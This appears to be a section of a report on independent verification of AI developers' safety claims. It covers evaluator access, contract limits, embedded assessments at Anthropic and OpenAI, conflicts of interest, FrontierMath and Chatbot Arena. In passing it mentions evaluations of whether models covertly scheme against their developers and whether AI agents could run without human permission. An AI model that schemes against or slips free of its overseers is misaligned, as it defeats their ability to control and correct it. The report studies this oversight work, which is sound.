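For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR tries to mark where such evidence affected its conclusions, so readers can see where they are relying on METR's word.

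Nearly all of this material came from Anthropic, the company under review. An evaluator that can only read what it receives may be checking the developer's honesty with evidence that the developer selected. Different kinds of access are therefore more useful in combination. If an employee mentioned a failed test in an interview, the evaluator could ask for the log, repeat the test on the model and compare the results. To hide the failure, the developer would have had to falsify the employee's account, the log and the repeated test consistently.

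### What each assurance level takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit can give, not how safe the developer is. A company could fail a level 2 audit, and a level 1 audit could correctly conclude that a company is safe. The levels differ in how much the auditor examines rather than assumes.

Today's best audits are at level 1, where the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In the running example, the auditor might run its own 300 requests but accept the developer's statements that the model it received is the deployed one and that the company's test records are complete.

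At level 2, the paper's near-term goal, the auditor sees more non-public information and assesses risk across the whole company. It might check the release records itself to see which model customers were using, and find out who can weaken the safeguards after the audit. It would still have to assume the records were genuine.

Level 3 relies on fewer assumptions, and level 4 is meant to rely on none that a deceptive company could seriously exploit. For the 99% claim, a level 4 auditor would have to rule out forged logs and a second, less protected model that the developer had hidden. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots to make these two levels feasible.

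The company-wide view matters at every level because it helps prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a system and draws conclusions about the whole. This error is easy to make with the 99% certificate, because safeguards on the public model may work perfectly while the developer's own staff use a version without them, or while a thief copies the model and removes them.

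### How a contract can limit a finding

Evaluators usually get non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. These contracts can limit what an evaluator reports in several ways.

One is the scope of the assessment. If the contract for the 99% test covers only requests sent in a single message, the evaluator can report truthfully and still miss that an attacker gets through by spreading a request over ten messages. In hiring, New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI tools. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

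An evaluator that gets the model a week before launch has little time to find disguised attacks, and its report may come out after customers have signed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix the problems found before publication. This delay is justified because a report describing a working attack on unrepaired safeguards would help attackers. But it needs a limit, or the developer can hold a report back indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

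Confidentiality clauses determine which evidence the evaluator may reveal, and a right of prior review lets the developer read the report before it is released. Prior review can improve a report, for example when the developer knows that the evaluator misread a log. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. But prior review does harm if the developer can also negotiate the conclusions.

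The most damaging term is a veto over publication. Suppose half of all developers commission a test from the honest verifier in the earlier calculations, which passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Each of them gets one test and publishes only a pass. A published pass is still as strong evidence as before, but no refusals are published. Out of 100 developers with true claims, 50 have no test and 5 have hidden a refusal. Out of 100 with false claims, 50 have no test and 40 have hidden a refusal. A hospital that sees no report can't tell whether a developer skipped the test or hid a refusal, so its belief in the claim drops from 50% to only 38%. Seeing a refusal would have lowered it to 11%.

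### The embedded assessments of autumn 2026

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the company and get access similar to its employees'. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this for frontier developers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does. Besides METR, it is working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It is also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

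Krywko reports that Amodei reserved a right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but ruled out redacting a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo's position is too strict for the chemical-weapons test, because a full report would include working attacks. Edwards's worry is harder to answer, because readers can't see what was redacted and so can't tell whether the company kept to its rule.

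A week after Anthropic's announcement, Evelyn Aswad, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. Employee-like access can't guarantee that by itself. Much depends on who settles disputes over redactions and whether an evaluator that hopes to keep its access will feel free to criticise.

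On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use.
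- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

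Apollo's task is the closest to verification as this report uses the word, because it starts from stated claims that evidence could refute. Goodfire's task is closer to consultancy, and the company's involvement shouldn't raise an outsider's confidence in OpenAI's claims unless Goodfire publishes evidence for them.

Transluce has published its terms in enough detail to compare them with an outside standard. In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed one such standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Steinhardt signed it in a personal capacity, two months before Transluce announced its agreement with OpenAI.

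| Condition in the open letter | Transluce's published terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Full editorial control | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Time-limited redactions, only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
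| Prompt, unfiltered communication with the board | Transluce can take concerns directly to the board's safety committee, which gets the unredacted findings |
| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Openness about access and terms | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined |
| Protection from retaliation | None mentioned |

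The terms are good on payment, openness and contact with the board, but weak on access and redaction. "Other non-public information" could cover almost anything an evaluator learns inside a company. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers call the programme far short of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's defenders can answer that no law required any of this, that these are pilots, and that Transluce and OpenAI intend a broader assessment in early 2027.

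Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and OpenAI's safety documents, so its pilot goes beyond querying a public model. But the pilot covers one group of tests, not the whole company, so it doesn't reach assurance level 2. It also falls short of what the research organisation GovAI recommends. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessments of model alignment and of the monitoring, security controls and permissions of internal AI agents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

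One term partly makes up for the redactions by letting Transluce tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right. Readers who learn of such an effect can lower their confidence in the conclusions, whereas if the evaluator had to stay silent, they would be left to assume that nothing important was missing.

According to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also agreed not to publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule may prevent a report from presenting one employee's mistaken remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the publication of the evidence that Chiodo considers most useful. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

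### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees are willing to talk. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers and that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety.

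According to Chan, OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust, said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information was involved or how they had mishandled it.

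Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says talking to METR was his job and he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI responded to the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

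The two accounts may be compatible, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share, or how. Companies have good reason to enforce such rules, since evaluators can leak or lose information too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company that wanted to discourage candour could explain itself in the same words that OpenAI used. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed, and neither is in the public statements.

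The effect on evaluators doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The researchers fear that communications about their dismissal have discouraged open disagreement about safety inside OpenAI. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job after dealing with METR, but not which rule he broke, has reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. A clear written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that fear even if OpenAI's decision was justified. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but it demands protection from retaliation for the evaluators, not for the employees who talk to them.

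## Conflicts of interest among those who check AI developers

A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that gives a verifier a reason to reach a particular finding regardless of the evidence. An evaluator can have one even with the skill to find a fault, the access to look for it and the freedom to report it. If the firm that certifies the 99% claim owns shares in the developer, it has a conflict before testing begins, even if it then runs the test perfectly.

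A conflict of interest differs from bias, which is a systematic gap between a verifier's findings and what the evidence supports. A verifier with no ties can be biased, for instance because its scoring rule is too lenient. A conflict also differs from corruption, in which a firm knowingly passes a false claim in return for money or favours. People confuse conflicts with a shared outlook as well. An evaluator and a developer who both think chemical weapons matter far more than patients' privacy may neglect the same privacy fault, though neither gains by it.

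These conflicts need different remedies. Selling the shares ends the conflict they create, and a prosecutor can deal with corruption. Neither step would help with a shared outlook, which calls for a second evaluator who starts from different assumptions.

### How honest people lean without noticing

The certifier in Strausz's model of bribery knowingly weighs a bribe against its future profits. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether bias from conflicts of interest is always deliberate. They compared what people affiliated with an interested party stated in public with what they judged in private, including judgments for which they had a clear incentive to be objective. If the bias were always deliberate, only the public statements should have favoured their side. The private judgments did too, and Moore and colleagues conclude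 that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

An experiment like this can't establish how large the effect is among AI evaluators, who have professional reputations to protect but also ties that last for years. It does show that sincerity is little protection against bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), a paper about the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, calls the process "moral seduction" because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. One psychological explanation is that self-interest influences judgment automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought.

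An evaluator's slight bias towards the developer can determine whether a claim is certified. Suppose the safeguards clearly block 297 of 300 requests and give partial answers to the other three. As calculated earlier, a single failure among 300 prevents certification at 95% confidence, so the evaluator can certify the claim only by counting all three partial answers as blocks. If an impartial scorer would count each one as a block half the time, independently, the claim passes 12.5% of the time. If a scorer who favours the developer would do so 70% of the time, it passes 34% of the time. Each of these scoring decisions would look defensible if reviewed alone.

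### Fees, repeat work and access

The most familiar conflict of interest is a fee from the company under review. Fixing the fee in advance helps less than it seems to, because the developer still decides whom to hire next time. If an evaluator charges $200,000 for a test and expects to repeat it in each of the next four years, an unwelcome finding could put $800,000 of future income at risk. The hope of repeat work is strongest when one developer provides much of an evaluator's income.

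Some evaluators refuse such fees. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. (Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and sell the use of their models.) Gyges (2026), in the polemic *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the developers' main product and that those given to METR are worth millions of dollars. Part of this objection is weak, since any test of a model uses tokens. But METR also uses them for research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them would hinder that work.

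An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for future access. In early 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that reliance on good working relationships influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

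METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report. Leaving out weak claims is also good practice. It produces bias only if the evaluator holds flattering claims to a lower standard, and METR's account of what it left out mentions only unflattering ones. Still, that account is direct evidence that the need for access affected what METR published.

Another conflict arises when a verifier has consulted on the controls under review, because it may end up assessing its own work. A firm that advised a developer on its chemical-weapons filter would have to admit its own mistake if it later found the filter faulty. Apollo Research has a mild conflict of this kind. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo staff had already worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly works against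 its developer. They are now assessing OpenAI's training for the same problem. Stress-testing is closer to checking than to consulting, and it gave Apollo relevant experience. The conflict would be much more serious if Apollo had designed the training.

### Shares, jobs, donors and rivals

Equity ties an evaluator's wealth to the developer's reputation. An evaluator holding $500,000 of shares would lose $50,000 if a damning report cut the share price by 10%. This is why Anthropic's conditions rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. Evaluators have the same incentive if their spouse holds shares, or if they used to work for the developer and kept their shares after leaving.

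An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still have friends, loyalties or shares there, and one who might work for it in future has reason not to offend it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples of both. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Another consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of its models. Bak-Coleman also reports, citing METR's disclosures, that an evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The form METR filled in covered only simultaneous employment, so METR's answer of "No" was accurate.

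Family ties can also create conflicts of interest. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The investigator was therefore not assessing OpenAI while married to a board member of its parent foundation, though a reader might also want to know when discussions about the seat began.

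Donors are a more remote influence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 28 November 2026) maps ties around the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedding evaluators. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that advises donors. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and invites corrections to the map, which was made with extensive help from AI.

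Gyges traces one such chain to METR. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR but concedes that this is unproven.

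According to its website, METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. That summary of its rules doesn't mention investors in those companies. A donor's stake affects findings only if the evaluator expects to lose grants over a harsh report, or if the donor picks evaluators who are likely to be lenient. The map of connections can't show whether either has happened, but it gives those who rely on an evaluator a reason to ask what share of its budget comes from people who own part of the company under review.

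A conflict of interest can also work against the developer. According to Bak-Coleman, who links to Goodfire's funding announcement, Anthropic invested in April 2025 in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire has a shareholder that could gain from a damaging finding about OpenAI or from a look at how OpenAI trains its models. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the conflict poses little danger to relying parties, but more to OpenAI's confidentiality.

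### Distrust of effective altruism

Many people at these organisations have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed a lot of money towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Curi reported in September that critics had singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for these links and for their ties to the companies they would police. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading developers.

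An evaluator's ties to effective altruism are partly money and jobs, and partly a shared outlook. The money might make the evaluator lenient towards a company in which its donors have invested. The outlook might make the evaluator severe, since people who joined the field because they fear catastrophe may read ambiguous results as alarming. It might also lead evaluator and developer to focus on the same few dangers and neglect others. Critics who object to these ties should specify which error they think the ties cause, because an evaluator needs different evidence to answer a charge of leniency than a charge of alarmism.

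### The size of the effect in drug research

AI evaluation has too short a history to show how much such ties change findings, but medicine has a long record of one of them, sponsorship by the manufacturer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons between drug and device studies with this kind of sponsorship and studies with other sponsors. It is a Cochrane review, part of a well-known series that pools evidence from medical research.

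*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviews 75 papers. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable efficacy results (risk ratio 1.27). If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83). That estimate comes from six papers and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.98, so the true difference could be large or very small.

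Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks of a study's methods could not explain the bias they detected. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study that the reviewers discussed, including how the question is framed, how the data are analysed, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. All of these have equivalents in the 99% test. An evaluator could follow its written method exactly and still favour the developer by choosing blunt requests or describing three partial answers as "minor".

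An effect of this size would make a certificate weaker evidence that a claim is true. The honest verifier in the earlier calculations passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so if half of all claims are true, it passes 55% of them. Raising that rate by 27% gives about 70%. If all the extra passes went to false claims, a relying party's confidence in a claim that passed would be 64% instead of 82%. If as many as possible went to true claims, that confidence would be 72%.

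As with Goldman's cancer-drug figures, part of the gap may reflect which products companies chose to sponsor. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* adds that 19 papers on the size of treatment effects gave varied results, which the reviewers could not combine. The comparison with AI is also limited because the review concerns sponsorship by the manufacturer, which most resembles a developer paying its own evaluator. It does not estimate the effect of free tokens, a shared office or a donor with shares.

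### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 involved several of these ties. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, who worked from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

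As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment, and it used the tokens mostly for data analysis. If one member of such a small team was discussing a job with Anthropic, that person's judgment may have influenced the assessment considerably, depending on which parts they worked on. Under METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the full details of such conflicts and how the staff involved contributed. This is a good test, but readers can apply it only if METR publishes those details.

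METR acknowledged in an earlier report, which Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Redactions make these ties harder to discount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts can't repeat the main steps of the assessment, so they have to rely more on METR's impartiality, and ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for unconscious bias.

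It is unclear which finding Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast, while a regulator might see it as a warning. The developer's preference is obvious for the 99% claim, so an evaluator's bias would be easier to predict.

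### The evaluators' defence

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a serious argument, because excluding everyone who has worked at a leading developer, or has close friends there, could leave an impartial team that cannot design a hard test. Incompetence can do more damage than bias, since it can make a certificate worthless, while a certificate from the biased verifier described above would still raise belief from 50% to at least 64%.

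Scarcity explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were oil or tobacco firms, and argues that public trust matters as well as actual influence. Gyges argues separately that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to check a company that employs thousands. But the alternatives have ties too. Booz Allen, a large contractor that Curi mentions as another evaluator of AI systems, does this work for clients, so it may have fewer friends at the developers but a stronger interest in repeat business.

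METR has also published findings that no developer would have chosen. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

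A fully captured verifier would have approved both reports, so these findings are strong evidence against capture. They are weaker evidence against milder bias, because an evaluator that favours a company can still criticise it, but less often or more gently than the evidence warrants.

### What would show bias

AI evaluation has produced far too few cases to test for bias by comparing the pass rates of evaluators with and without ties to developers. Suppose evaluators with ties pass 40% of false claims and those without ties pass 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 80 false claims from each group, and would have to know independently that the claims were false. So we can conclude very little from the lack of statistical evidence of bias among AI evaluators.

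Smaller studies could be more informative if several people judged the same evidence. In the 99% test, a researcher could remove the developer's name from the 300 answers and ask independent scorers to grade them again. If everyone used the same written rule and the original evaluator had counted many more partial answers as blocks than the new scorers did, that would be evidence of bias. A researcher could also tell randomly chosen scorers that they were working for the developer, and the others that they were working for an insurer. A difference between the two groups' scores would show the effect of affiliation alone.

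It would also help if evaluators published the changes they make after companies comment on drafts. METR sent the four companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. Readers could count how many such changes softened a criticism and how many sharpened one. Softening alone would not prove bias, since companies have more reason to report errors that make them look worse than errors that make them look better. A change would suggest bias if the evaluator weakened a criticism although the evidence for it had not changed.

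## Third parties that produce the evidence

An evaluator with no ties to a developer may still rely on evidence from someone with such ties. Suppose the firm that certifies the 99% claim buys its 300 harmful requests from a test maker, and the developer has already seen them. The developer can train its filter to block those requests, so the filter will pass whether or not the claim is true. A 30% chance of such a leak weakens a pass as much as the 30% chance of capture did in the earlier calculations, so a pass raises belief in the claim from 50% to only 68%.

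A second verifier may not help much if it uses the same test set as the first. Suppose both verifiers are honest and each test set has a 30% chance of having leaked. Two passes raise belief in the claim to 82% if the tests were written separately, but only to 73% if the verifiers share one set, because a single leak misleads both.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, Epoch first publicly acknowledged that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

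In January a contractor on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. To prevent leaks, the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not to email about the problems.

Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with others or to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but conceded that it had not done so systematically.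 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised on LessWrong and wrote that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal.

All of that comes from Epoch's own statements. Critics also suspected that OpenAI had used the problems to improve o3, but nobody has shown that it did. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Commenters replied that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by scoring many experimental versions of a model and keeping whatever raises the score. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all". The contractor had passed on a rumour that it had, but accepted that the rumour was wrong if McAleese's denial was true. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for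 it before running its own test.

The 50 held-back problems were meant to allow such a test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer calls Epoch's messages about them muddled, because Glazer had at first promised problems that OpenAI had never seen. The set is also small, so it could expose heavy tuning but not slight tuning. If a model that can really solve 20% of such problems scored 25% on the ones OpenAI held, the 5-point gap would be smaller than its standard error of about 6 points.

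In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored lower than the 25% OpenAI had reported. The 25% was probably an upper bound from a version with more computing power, according to BusinessGhana. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons for such gaps, including better supporting software at OpenAI and a different selection of problems (180 in OpenAI's runs, 290 in Epoch's). The lower score is therefore weak evidence that o3 had an unfair advantage. But anyone who took 25% as the public version's score was mistaken, even if OpenAI reported its own test accurately.

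FrontierMath also contained far more errors than Epoch realised. According to Epoch AI, expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version of 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these made up 42% of the problems, about eight times the earlier estimate.

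Such errors can hide how good a model is. If the answer key were wrong for a third of the problems, a model that solved every problem would score only about 67%. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its grading of one very hard problem and credited five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models with solving it. There is no sign that OpenAI's funding caused the errors. Epoch found and published them itself, but for more than a year an honest verifier using FrontierMath would have repeated them.

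### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Leaderboards have a different weakness, because developers may be able to choose which of their results appear. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at π_i/(π_i + π_j). It reports the strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

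Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants under false names and published a score only for the model they released. Between January and March 2025, before the launch of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants, or 43 including those on Arena's image leaderboard. Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories in that period.

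Choosing the best of many variants inflates a score because each score depends partly on which users happened to vote and what they asked. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 350/√n points after n votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of several is usually too high. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of a model and each got 1,000 votes, the best copy would score about 22 points above its true strength on average. With 3,000 votes each, the excess would be about 13 points.

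Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

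Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that the gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, so Arena's figure is plausible as the gain from luck alone.

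But variants usually differ in quality too. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Aya-Vision model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the model Arena's voters prefer is also the one that suits other users, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that it may not be, because models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

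Singh and colleagues tested this by training a small model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, it beat a rival 23.5% of the time on a set of 500 Arena questions. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of the time, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on one test without improving on another. It doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard because, as Arena points out, an AI judge rather than human voters decided the winners.

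The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Arena's leaderboard was customised to optimise for human preference, and Arena had to add the publicly available version separately. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Someone who chose the public version because of the original ranking would have been relying on a test of a different model.

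Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors, competes on the leaderboard, so it had an interest in the findings. The paper discloses this. Arena denies favouring large developers, saying that anyone could test private variants and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this skips over the main problem, which is that the scores of withdrawn variants stay hidden.

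Arena has since changed its rules, though less than Singh and colleagues wanted.

| Issue | What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky scores | Publish the score of every variant, with no retractions | Since 2025, a warning label on some scores until enough new votes arrive; scores of withdrawn variants remain private |
| Number of variants | A public limit, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
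| Retired models | A full public list | A public list since June 2025 |

The warning label now applies more broadly. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) published in May 2025, it applied only if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and it stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it applied to any model tested anonymously before release, though the rules no longer include a vote threshold for removing it. If Arena pools new votes with the old ones, the new votes reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it. If a variant's score was 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would leave it about 10 points too high.

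Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. In 2025 Arena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but the current rules mention sharing only "a fraction of the data".

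### Compliance reports and the Delve allegations

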